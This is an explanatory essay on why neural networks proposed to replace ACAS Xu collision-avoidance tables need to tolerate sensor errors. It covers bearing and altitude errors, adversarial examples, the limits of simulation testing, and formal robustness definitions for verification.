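# Why neural networks that decide how aircraft avoid collisions must tolerate small input errors

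## Aircraft collision avoidance and the neural networks proposed for it

An airborne collision avoidance system detects other aircraft near the one carrying it and recommends a manoeuvre when a collision threatens. It works independently of air traffic control. Such systems have been widespread on airliners since the mid-1990s, and engineers have also developed versions for unmanned aircraft. For some of these versions, researchers have proposed using a neural network to choose the manoeuvre. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands of numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. The network would act on measurements of the other aircraft's position and velocity, which are always slightly wrong. If errors of that size can change which manoeuvre the network chooses, that is a safety problem. How serious it is depends on what the system decides, what inputs it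 uses, and how large the errors in those inputs are.

### The last minute before a collision

Airspace design and flight planning prevent most conflicts between aircraft. Eastbound and westbound traffic, for example, fly at different altitudes. Air traffic controllers deal with the remaining conflicts, or pilots do so by eye where no controller is on duty. Collision avoidance is the final layer, and according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), it mostly acts in the last minute before an impending collision. Katz and colleagues call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder. The manoeuvre the system recommends is called an advisory. Safety studies mostly count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite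 an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. TCAS assumes that both aircraft will continue in straight lines at constant speed. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both pilots comply. The rules are hard to maintain. As Katz and colleagues explain, a small change to one threshold can alter the collision risk and the alert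 rate in ways that are difficult to predict, and nuisance alerts grew more frequent as traffic became denser.

ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, replaces the rules with a lookup table of scores. Its designers divide the possible encounters into a finite grid of states. For each state and each advisory they specify how likely every possible next state is, since nobody can be sure what either aircraft will do. They also specify rewards: a large penalty for a collision, and smaller penalties for alerting, for strengthening an advisory and for reversing one. A technique known as dynamic programming then fills in the table, working backwards from the moment of collision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update as

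$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. In words, an advisory scores its immediate reward plus the average value of the best that the system can do afterwards. In flight, the computer looks up the scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the highest one. (Some versions store costs instead, and the lowest wins.)

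The resulting advice can be counterintuitive. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, the table's advice is to wait, because an early climb may lead into the intruder's path.

ACAS X also makes some allowance for measurement error at the moment of decision. TCAS works from a single best estimate of where the intruder is. In ACAS X, a tracking filter produces a small set of possible states $s^{(i)}$, each with a weight $b(s^{(i)})$, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted average:

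$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

### What ACAS Xu decides

ACAS Xu is the member of the ACAS X family for larger unmanned aircraft. It can advise vertical manoeuvres as well as turns, but the neural-network research concerns its horizontal logic, which issues one of five advisories about once a second: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists seven inputs. The last column of the table shows how the network version handles each one.

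| Input | Meaning | Role in the network version |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | goes into the network |
| θ | direction to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | goes into the network |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | goes into the network |
| v_own | ownship's speed | goes into the network |
| v_int | intruder's speed | goes into the network |
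| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | selects which network to run |
| a_prev | previous advisory | selects which network to run |

The input τ is the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The horizontal logic needs no other vertical information, because a turn does not change altitude. The previous advisory is included to keep successive advisories consistent. After "weak right", for example, the table favours further right turns over a reversal.

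### Why a network, and how it replaces the table

Neural networks were proposed for this job to save storage. Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores for ACAS Xu. The developers thinned these by a factor of 180, leaving a grid of 120 million states with five scores each, or just over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues estimated that older avionics could hold less than 120 MB. Newer computers can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues report that ordinary block compression was adequate for the tables of ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, which advises only climbs and descents. The horizontal ACAS Xu table would not shrink enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) claims that ACAS X as a whole cannot run on current avionics, which looks too broad given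 the results for ACAS Xa.

A neural network can stand in for the table because it computes scores instead of storing them. It passes its inputs through a series of layers, each made up of simple units. Every unit multiplies the values from the layer before by its own weights, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. In these networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With $x_i$ for the values in layer $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ for its weights and constants, the whole calculation is

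$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i)$$

and a final layer without the ReLU produces the five scores. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to those in the table. The scores of a trained network vary continuously with its inputs. The advisory does not, because it is whichever score happens to be highest.

Small errors in the scores can change the advice, because in many states the best advisory scores only slightly higher than the second best. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with an asymmetric penalty, which was larger for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others than for the opposite errors. The network trained this way reproduced the table's turn advisories 90 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 percent with an ordinary squared-error penalty. Over all states, a single large network disagreed with the table in about 2 percent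 of cases and took up 2.4 MB.

That network was also fifty times slower than a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. Julian and colleagues instead trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. The system runs only the one that applies. These are the ACAS Xu networks, and each has six hidden layers of 45 units, which makes 270 ReLUs and about 11,000 adjustable numbers. Because τ helps determine which network runs, an error in τ can switch the system to a different network, while an error in distance or bearing only slightly changes the input to the same one.

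The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. Over 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table. This was partly because the table deducts a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict" in certain states, to stop the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still converging. The score drops abruptly at the edge of that region. A continuous function fits such a drop badly, and trying to fit it made the scores less accurate elsewhere too. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output by formula. They also changed the training to account for adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to its scores in flight. With the final version, the probability was 1.45 in 10,000, with slightly more reversals than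 the table.

This result suggests that the network is about as safe as the table in simulation. The paper presents it as an improvement, but the network had about 1,451 near mid-air collisions against the table's 1,472, a gap that chance could easily produce. The paper also points out that no number of simulated encounters shows how a network behaves in states that were not simulated.

### Two simplified systems for research

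ACAS Xu's own tables were not public when much of this research began, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two similar open-source systems, which they describe as notional examples. HorizontalCAS, or HCAS, has the same five turn advisories but holds both aircraft's speeds constant. It uses 40 networks, each with three inputs (distance, bearing and relative heading) and five hidden layers of 25 units. VerticalCAS, or VCAS, advises climbs and descents. It has nine advisories and nine networks, whose inputs are the relative altitude, the ownship's vertical rate and the time until horizontal separation is lost. The intruder is assumed to fly level. The VCAS networks reduce a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB and give the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time.

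Results on HCAS and VCAS do not necessarily apply to a full system. According to Christensen and colleagues, the state spaces of the real ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu specifications are up to four orders of magnitude larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables.

### What aircraft actually use

These networks are research prototypes, and no aircraft uses one as an approved collision avoidance system. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still treated certification of such a network as a goal.

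European mandates cover only TCAS II version 7.1 and the table-based ACAS Xa (with its companion ACAS Xo, for special operations), according to the 2025 *ACAS Guide* from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management. ACAS Xu and a version for small drones, ACAS sXu, already have published standards, but in April 2025 neither was approved for European airspace. Even ACAS Xa was being introduced slowly. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added provisions for ACAS X to the international standards, with a planned application date of 3 November 2022. The European ATM Master Plan's *Enhanced Airborne Collision Avoidance for Commercial Air Transport normal operations* schedules first operation of ACAS Xa for the end of 2025 and full operation for the end of 2035. These are planning dates and don't show how many aircraft have the equipment.

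The ACAS X standards prescribe a logic table and the code that reads it. Katz and colleagues consider the move from written rules to an optimised table already a large step for regulators, and they expect neural networks to need new certification processes.

### Where input errors come from, and how large they are

Bearing is the least accurate of the measurements. A TCAS unit sends out a radio interrogation, and the intruder's transponder replies. The delay of the reply gives the distance quite well. The unit estimates the direction from small differences in the signal across a directional antenna, with a root-mean-square error of roughly 6 to 7 degrees. At 8,000 feet, an error of that size puts the intruder about 840 to 980 feet to one side of its true position, which is more than the 500-foot radius of a near mid-air collision. The errors also persist from one reading to the next, so averaging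 a few seconds of readings does not remove them.

This is what ended an earlier attempt at horizontal advisories. In the early 1990s engineers worked on TCAS III, which would have told pilots to turn as well as climb or descend. To do that, the system must predict how far apart the aircraft will pass, and Burgess, Altman and Wood (1994), in *TCAS*, showed that the error in that prediction depends heavily on the error in the bearing's rate of change. The geometry makes the reason clear. If neither aircraft turns, the miss distance is

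$$m = \frac{r^2\,\dot\theta}{V}$$

where $r$ is the distance, $\dot\theta$ the rate at which the bearing changes (in radians per second) and $V$ the relative speed. Take an intruder 20,000 feet away with a relative speed of 1,000 feet per second, about 20 seconds from closest approach. An error of only a tenth of a degree per second shifts the predicted miss distance by about 700 feet. Burgess (1995) concluded that bearings from a typical TCAS III installation were too inaccurate to support horizontal advisories. He also found that the errors depend on the airframe and on objects near the antenna, to the point that no single error model could cover every installation. A tolerance that is generous on one aircraft may be too tight on another.

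ACAS Xu can do better than TCAS III because it has other sources of position data. Many aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived position through a service called ADS-B, and a bearing calculated from two such positions avoids most of the antenna's error. ACAS Xu must still check those broadcasts by interrogation, and if an intruder has no transponder, the system must rely on radar or cameras, which have their own errors.

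Older transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet and newer ones in steps of 25 feet, so the reported altitude can be off by half a step even with a perfect altimeter. The ACAS Xu logic uses altitude to calculate τ. If two aircraft are closing vertically at 500 feet per minute, a 50-foot error changes τ by 6 seconds. HCAS has a separate set of networks for every 5 seconds of τ when τ is small, so that error is enough to switch to a different network.

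The information a collision avoidance system acts on can also be out of date. TCAS interrogates an intruder every five seconds, or every second once the threat is higher, and the filter that smooths the replies lags when the intruder begins to turn. The decision adds more delay. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models ACAS Xu with a controller that samples the state at the start of one second and issues a command that takes effect at the start of the next. At the model's assumed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, two aircraft flying head-on close another 1,300 feet in that time. If there is a pilot, their response takes further time.

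Some error comes from the software. HCAS rounds τ down to the nearest of eight values, so a true 59 seconds becomes 40. Its table also rounds bearing to the nearest of 41 values covering the full circle. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. A network trained on the table does not round bearing this way. Someone with a suitable transmitter can also send false replies or positions, which can cause far larger errors than the sensors produce by themselves.

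Researchers who test the networks often state perturbations on a normalised scale rather than in feet or degrees, because Julian and colleagues rescaled every input to a range of one before training. On that scale, a bearing change of 0.01 is 3.6 degrees, and the typical bearing error of a TCAS antenna is a little under 0.02.

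## Why sharp changes in output make a controller hard to trust

A collision avoidance system has to choose an advisory from readings that may be several degrees off. Its safety therefore depends on what it would advise across the whole range of states that fit those readings. The argument against letting a neural network do this alone has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The controller sees a measured state, never the true one.
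2. Engineers train and test a network at finitely many states, and ordinary training does not limit what the network does between them.
3. If the output can jump within the measurement error, a correct result at one state does not carry over to its neighbours.
4. Some wrong advisories leave the aircraft too little time to recover.
5. So a network with no known bound on such jumps should not have sole control.

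Real sensor errors are large enough to matter where a controller's output changes sharply. ACAS X reduces the problem by averaging its scores over several possible states, but it derives those states from the same imperfect measurements, and they can all fall outside a narrow region where the advice is different.

The claim about recovery time is also fairly well supported. The 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues describes a region of the vertical ACAS X logic where a collision is imminent but the best choice is to do nothing, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. An aircraft that loses a few seconds to a wrong advisory can end up in that region. The system decides again every second, so many wrong advisories may do no harm, but the argument holds as long as some are irrecoverable. Closed-loop analysis is needed to determine how often wrong advisories cause harm.

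The conclusion is fairly narrow, since it does not apply to a network that has a backup or a known bound on its jumps in output. It also assumes that no other evidence could replace such a bound. A defender of the networks could reply that simulation has already shown them to be safe, that nobody is attacking their inputs, or that the output of ordinary software also jumps.

### How the concern arose

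Concern about what networks do between their training examples began with image classifiers, which label pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly labelled image that would make a network label it wrongly. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the difference. Changes averaging about 0.65 percent of the pixel range made a classifier called AlexNet label a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches. They named these altered inputs adversarial examples. The result was puzzling because the same networks did well on new images. A good test score shows that a network is right on the test images, and it had seemed safe to assume that it would also be right on images almost identical to them.

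Nothing in ordinary training guarantees this. A ReLU network's scores are continuous, but they can still change very steeply. Szegedy and colleagues showed how to calculate a ceiling on the steepness once training is over. A layer with weights $W_k$ can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $\|W_k\|$ (the largest singular value of the matrix), and a ReLU never increases a difference. Over $K$ such layers, the factors multiply:

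$$\|\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)\| \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|\,\|r\|$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's output, $x$ the input and $r$ the perturbation. The bounds for AlexNet's eight weighted layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, roughly 800,000, is an upper bound on the steepness of the whole network. The true steepness may be far lower. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one rules them out.

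*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that linear classifiers, which are much simpler than deep networks, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many people had thought this flaw was specific to deep networks.

Researchers then found the weakness in controllers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested networks that play Atari games from four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers shifted every pixel up or down by the same small amount, using a linear approximation of the network to choose the most harmful direction. In many cases a shift of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small for a standard 8-bit image to record, cut the game score by half or more. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) compared such crafted changes with random noise.

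*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this concern to ACAS Xu. (Guy Katz led this work, and Sydney Katz led the 2025 survey.) Its reasoning matches the second and third premises: a network learns from a finite set of examples and must then handle inputs it was never trained or tested on, so small changes in input should not cause large spikes in output. For ACAS Xu, the training examples are the points of the table's grid, and training penalizes errors only at those points. Experiments are needed to determine whether realistic sensor errors change the resulting networks' advice.

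### What simulation can establish

Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters and found the networks about as safe as the table. How strong this evidence is depends on how rare a failure one needs to rule out.

Suppose that each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

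$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller completes n test runs without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand runs without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion such runs, all representative of real flight.

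In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, analyzed this problem for software in general. Life-critical systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours. At $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that anyone can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

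Those waiting times assume that tests run in real time. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they operate. Collision avoidance is close to that exception, because encounters are rare and a computer can simulate them far faster than aircraft can fly them. Simulating three billion encounters at a thousand per second would take about five weeks, which is burdensome but not prohibitive.

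One in a billion per encounter may also be a stricter target than this system needs. According to the 2025 survey, jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, with all layers of protection combined. Julian and colleagues' simulations also provide strong evidence about average risk over the simulated encounters. A type of failure that never occurred in 10 million encounters could still have a rate of 3 in 10 million, but the networks had about 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, so an unseen failure at that rate would add 0.2 percent to the total.

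The simulated encounters may not represent real ones. They come from statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other, and the models updated for ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. Suppose a network gives disastrous advice in one narrow geometry that makes up one in 100 million of the model's encounters. Ten million simulations would probably never include it. If a new drone route made that geometry one in 5,000 encounters on the route, the defect would cause near mid-air collisions there at a higher rate than the simulations found from all causes combined. A wrong model of sensor error could hide a defect in the same way, and Burgess found that bearing errors differ between airframes.

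Engineers can search for rare failures more efficiently. Importance sampling generates dangerous encounters more often than they would naturally occur, then reweights the results to compensate. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failures. Katz and colleagues explain in the survey that these methods cannot guarantee performance because they do not cover every scenario. The reweighted estimate also depends on the encounter model. A clean record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining can change thousands of weights at once, so the count of clean runs has to start again afterward.

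### Whether it matters that nobody is attacking the inputs

Adversarial examples come from a deliberate search for inputs that cause errors, while sensor noise is not chosen to cause them. This difference has a large effect on the error rates of image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues trained three networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with an error rate of 2.0 to 2.1 percent on the test images. Worst-case changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 raised the targeted network's error rate to 100 percent, while random noise of the same size raised it only to between 2.2 and 2.6 percent.

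Most of this gap comes from the number of inputs. Close to a given input, a decision boundary is often nearly flat, and only the part of an error that points straight at the boundary can carry the input across it. A worst-case error points entirely in that direction. A random error of length $\varepsilon$ is spread over all $d$ directions, and the part that points at the boundary is typically only

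$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A random error must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as a worst-case error to change the decision. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this up to constant factors for boundaries that do not curve too much. Those factors can be large for a single random direction, so the figures below are only a rough guide.

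| Network | Inputs ($d$) | Random error needed, relative to worst case ($\sqrt{d}$) |
|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu network | 5 | 2.2 |
| Digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues | 784 | 28 |
| Atari players of Huang and colleagues | 28,224 | 168 |

With five inputs, random error is almost as dangerous as deliberate error. Real sensor errors can be worse than this comparison suggests, because they are not spread evenly over the inputs, and sensors measure bearing least accurately. Where a change in bearing would change the advice, an ordinary bearing error in the wrong direction is the worst-case error.

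However, having few inputs also helps the network. When Huang and colleagues shifted 28,224 pixels by 0.001 each, the small effects on a score could add up. With only five inputs, the scores must change much more steeply for a tiny perturbation to matter. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that ACAS Xu experts accepted some adversarial examples for one of the networks as valid, but considered them border cases of little importance. A five-input network probably has fewer places where a tiny error changes the advice, but ordinary noise has a good chance of changing it at the places that do exist.

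If random noise is the main concern, engineers can calculate how likely it is to change the advice, instead of looking for the smallest error that could. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) describes an analysis of ACAS Xu that bounds this probability for white noise added to a sensor reading. Unlike white noise, an antenna's bearing error is not independent from one reading to the next.

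An attacker does not need access to the sensors either. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated humanoid robots to defeat opponents by moving in ways that made the opponent's network fail, even though the opponent's observations were accurate. A collision avoidance system also observes another aircraft's movements, so a hostile aircraft could in principle make it fail in the same way. The method worked better in environments with more dimensions, which suggests that a five-input network is less vulnerable.

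### Conventional software jumps too

When a climb and a descent would leave almost the same vertical separation, a few feet of altitude error can reverse TCAS's choice between them. The ACAS X tables also have boundaries between advisories. Any system that chooses from a short list of manoeuvres must switch between them somewhere, so sharp changes in output are not enough reason to reject a collision avoidance system.

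This reply is correct that the output of ordinary software can jump too. But the argument is about jumps that nobody has located or bounded, and networks differ from ordinary software in that respect.

The TCAS standard includes its logic as pseudocode. An engineer can find the comparison that decides between climbing and descending, calculate where the two sides are equal, and check what happens there. To allow for bad measurements, TCAS also withholds its advice when an intruder's track is highly uncertain, and a reviewer can read that condition and question its threshold.

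A computer can go through a table of 120 million states, though nobody could read it that way. ACAS X interpolates between stored scores, and an interpolated score always lies between the lowest and highest scores at the surrounding grid points. The computer can therefore find, in one pass, a limit on how much each score can vary within each grid cell.

A network has no comparable list. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked have 300 ReLUs each. Each ReLU either passes its value on or returns zero, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. The network follows a different linear formula in each combination, and pieces from many of these formulas make up its decision boundaries. Most of the combinations probably never occur, but the weights do not show which ones do. Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out that code review does not work on such software,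 and that a solver checking one property of a network may have to try every combination in the worst case.

Readable rules show where the advice changes, but not how this affects collision risk over a whole encounter, so even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis. Readable rules can also rest on mistaken assumptions. TCAS assumes pilots will respond to its advice in a standard way, and the 2025 survey lists its poor handling of other behaviour as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed air traffic control instructions that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Butler and Finelli's limits on testing apply to hand-written software as much as to networks.

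TCAS and the tables are therefore safer because engineers can find out where the advice changes and, for the tables, how sharply the scores can vary, not simply because people can inspect them. A network could offer the same assurance if a verification tool computed the same information from its weights, which is much easier for a small network with five inputs than for an image classifier.

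## What robustness means, and which changes of advice are correct

A verification tool can check a property only if it is stated exactly. "The output should not jump" is too vague because it does not specify whether the output is the advisory or the scores behind it, how close two inputs must be, or which inputs the requirement covers. Published definitions of robustness differ on these points, and the differences matter most near decision boundaries, where a change of advice may be correct.

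### Three definitions

Katz, Barrett and colleagues give three definitions of robustness in their 2017 paper on ACAS Xu. In the formulas below, $N(x)$ is the advisory that the network picks at input $x$, $C(N,x,\ell)$ is the score that the network gives to advisory $\ell$ at $x$, and $\|x-x_0\|$ is the distance between two inputs.

A network is δ-locally robust at a point $x_0$ if every input within distance δ of $x_0$ gets the same advisory:

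$$\forall x:\quad \|x-x_0\|\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x)=N(x_0)$$

This is close to what matters in flight, because the aircraft follows the advisory rather than the scores. But the property covers only a single point, so a network may have it at one point and lack it at the next. Someone also has to choose δ for each point. It should be large deep inside a region where the advice should be uniform, but near the edge a tiny δ may be acceptable. The definition also treats all changes of advice alike, so a change from weak left to strong left counts as much as one from strong left to strong right.

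A network is (δ, ε)-globally robust in a region $D$ if any two inputs in $D$ within δ of each other get nearly equal scores for every advisory:

$$\forall x_1,x_2\in D:\quad \|x_1-x_2\|\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \ell:\; |C(N,x_1,\ell)-C(N,x_2,\ell)|<\varepsilon$$

Global robustness uses one pair of numbers to cover infinitely many points. It can hold even across a decision boundary, because it limits how much the scores change but lets the advisory change. It therefore doesn't guarantee steady advice, since two inputs can have almost identical scores and opposite advisories. It is also much harder to check, because neither input is fixed and a solver has to analyze two copies of the network at once. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could do this only for networks with a few dozen ReLUs.

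They therefore recommended a compromise for the time being, which fixes one input and limits the scores:

$$\forall x:\quad \|x-x_0\|\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \ell:\; |C(N,x,\ell)-C(N,x_0,\ell)|<\varepsilon$$

Checking this local robustness of the scores requires only one copy of the network, and the property still makes sense at a point near a boundary. However, it covers only the points tested and does not by itself guarantee that the advice stays the same. It can also fail where nothing is wrong, because all five scores may drop steeply together as an intruder closes in, without any change in which one is highest.

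All three definitions apply to one network at a time, so they do not cover an altitude error that changes τ and switches the system to another network. Covering that error requires comparing networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes one such property, local equivalence, which requires two networks to produce similar outputs for the same input.

### From a score margin to a safe distance

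How much error the advice can tolerate depends on the margin between the best score and the others. Let $a$ be the advisory with the highest score at $x$, and $b$ any other advisory. The advice can change to $b$ only where the difference $Q_a-Q_b$ has fallen to zero. Suppose this difference changes by at most $K_{ab}$ per unit of distance, a limit known as a Lipschitz bound. Then any input $x'$ at which $b$ catches up with $a$ satisfies

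$$\|x'-x\| \;\ge\; \frac{Q_a(x)-Q_b(x)}{K_{ab}}$$

With five advisories there are four such distances, and the advice is safe out to the smallest of them.

Suppose a system has two advisories and only the bearing can be wrong. At the measured bearing, "clear of conflict" scores 10 and "weak left" scores 7. If the difference between the scores changes by at most 0.5 per degree, a bearing error of less than 3 / 0.5 = 6 degrees cannot change the advice. A typical TCAS antenna error of 6 to 7 degrees could therefore be just enough to change it. However, the difference may change more slowly than 0.5 per degree, so the advice might not change until the error reaches, for example, 10 degrees.

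The bound is on the difference between the two scores because bounding each score separately can greatly underestimate the safe distance. Suppose each score can change by up to 4 per degree. In the worst case, they move in opposite directions, so the difference changes by 8 per degree and the safe distance shrinks to less than 0.4 degrees. If the scores actually rise and fall together, this estimate is far too low.

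*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) builds this calculation into a network, which returns no answer when the margin is too small. The slope is bounded by multiplying the norms of the layers, the method that gave a ceiling of about 800,000 for AlexNet. Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge that a loose bound makes the network withhold answers more often than necessary.

If every score changes by less than ε, the gap between any two scores changes by less than 2ε, so the advice cannot change where the margin is at least 2ε.

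### Accuracy, generalisation and safety

A network that answers "clear of conflict" to every input satisfies all three definitions for any δ and ε, but it would never prevent a collision. Robustness is therefore useful only together with accuracy. Leino and Fredrikson report the share of test points at which a network is both right and provably robust. Their ACAS Xu network provably met a relaxed form of robustness at 80.5 percent of the test points, made up of 74.9 percent where its answer was also right and 5.6 percent where it was wrong.

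Generalisation is the ability to do well on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. Christensen and colleagues explain that their task is instead to compress a known table, so they train and test on the same complete set of grid points, which the network is meant to memorise. This does not test how the network behaves between the grid points, but robustness can help there. If the network gives the same correct advisory at every corner of a grid cell, and is locally robust at each corner out to half the grid spacing in every input, then it gives that advisory throughout the cell. This argument does not apply where the corners have different advisories.

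Safety depends on where the aircraft end up. Researchers have written requirements for ACAS Xu that address this more directly than robustness does. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the verification tool CAISAR, includes property φ3, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score when an intruder is directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the ownship. The constant network is robust but fails φ3, while a network that flipped between strong left and strong right throughout that region would satisfy φ3 without being robust. Even a network that is robust and faithful to its table is only as safe as the table.

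### What counts as a small error

When Katz and colleagues tested one of the ACAS Xu networks, they set δ to 0.018 for the rescaled inputs. MathWorks' worked example *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the constants needed to convert this value back to the original units.

| Input | One unit on the network's scale | 0.018 on that scale |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60,261 ft | 1,085 ft |
| Bearing | 360° | 6.5° |
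| Relative heading | 360° | 6.5° |
| Ownship speed | 1,100 ft/s | 19.8 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 1,200 ft/s | 21.6 ft/s |

For bearing, a tolerance of 0.018 is about the size of a typical TCAS antenna error. If those errors were normally distributed, roughly three readings in ten would fall outside it. For distance, the tolerance of 1,085 feet is generous, because radio ranging is fairly accurate and 1,085 feet is more than twice the radius of a near mid-air collision. A tolerance of 0.018 in each direction spans 2,170 feet and 13 degrees, which is larger than the φ3 region, which is 300 feet deep and about 7 degrees wide.

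The effect of a bearing error also grows with distance. An error of 6.5 degrees moves an intruder 2,000 feet away about 230 feet to the side, and one 60,000 feet away about 6,800 feet. A tolerance matched to the sensors would scale each input by the largest error $e_i$ expected in it:

$$d(x,x')=\max_i \frac{|x_i-x_i'|}{e_i}$$

A network robust out to $d=1$ would then tolerate every combination of errors within those limits.

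The distance formula also determines how errors in several inputs combine. One common choice limits the largest error, so all five inputs can be off by δ at once. Another limits the sum of the errors, and ordinary Euclidean distance lies between the two. All three allow the same error in a single input, but in five dimensions the Euclidean limit allows a ball with only 16 percent of the volume that the largest-error limit allows, and the sum limit allows 0.8 percent. *DeepSafe*, a study that looked for regions where an ACAS Xu network's advice is uniform, grouped inputs by Euclidean distance. Its solver could not express that distance, so the study limited the sum of the errors instead. Its proofs therefore cover only about 5 percent of the volume of each five-dimensional ball.

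A robustness test can also miss small changes in angle. Bearings of +179.9° and −179.9° both point almost directly behind the ownship and are 0.2° apart, but as numbers they differ by 359.8, which is 0.9994 on the network's scale, almost the full range. A test around +179.9° with δ = 0.018 therefore does not include −179.9°, and nothing in the network's arithmetic forces its outputs at the two bearings to agree.

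Important encounters lie exactly on this seam between 180 and −180 degrees. An intruder overtaking from directly behind has a bearing of 180 degrees, and one approaching head-on has a relative heading of 180 degrees. The published range for φ3 includes relative headings from about 177.6 to 180 degrees but omits the mirror-image headings from −180 to −177.6. Anyone writing such a property has to add the missing range by hand. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) does this for the bearing in one of its properties, combining the intervals from 0.7 to π radians and from −π to −0.7 radians.

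Measuring angles the short way round the circle would correct the test but not the network. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the seam is one reason their HCAS networks make more errors than their VCAS networks, whose inputs include no angles. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which would put the two bearings above only 0.0035 apart.

### Advice has to change somewhere

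A useful network must switch between advisories somewhere, as TCAS and the tables do, and inputs within δ of a switching point are not δ-locally robust, however small δ is. An output is locally robust at every point of a connected region only if it is constant there, so requiring local robustness at every point would rule out every useful system, including the tables.

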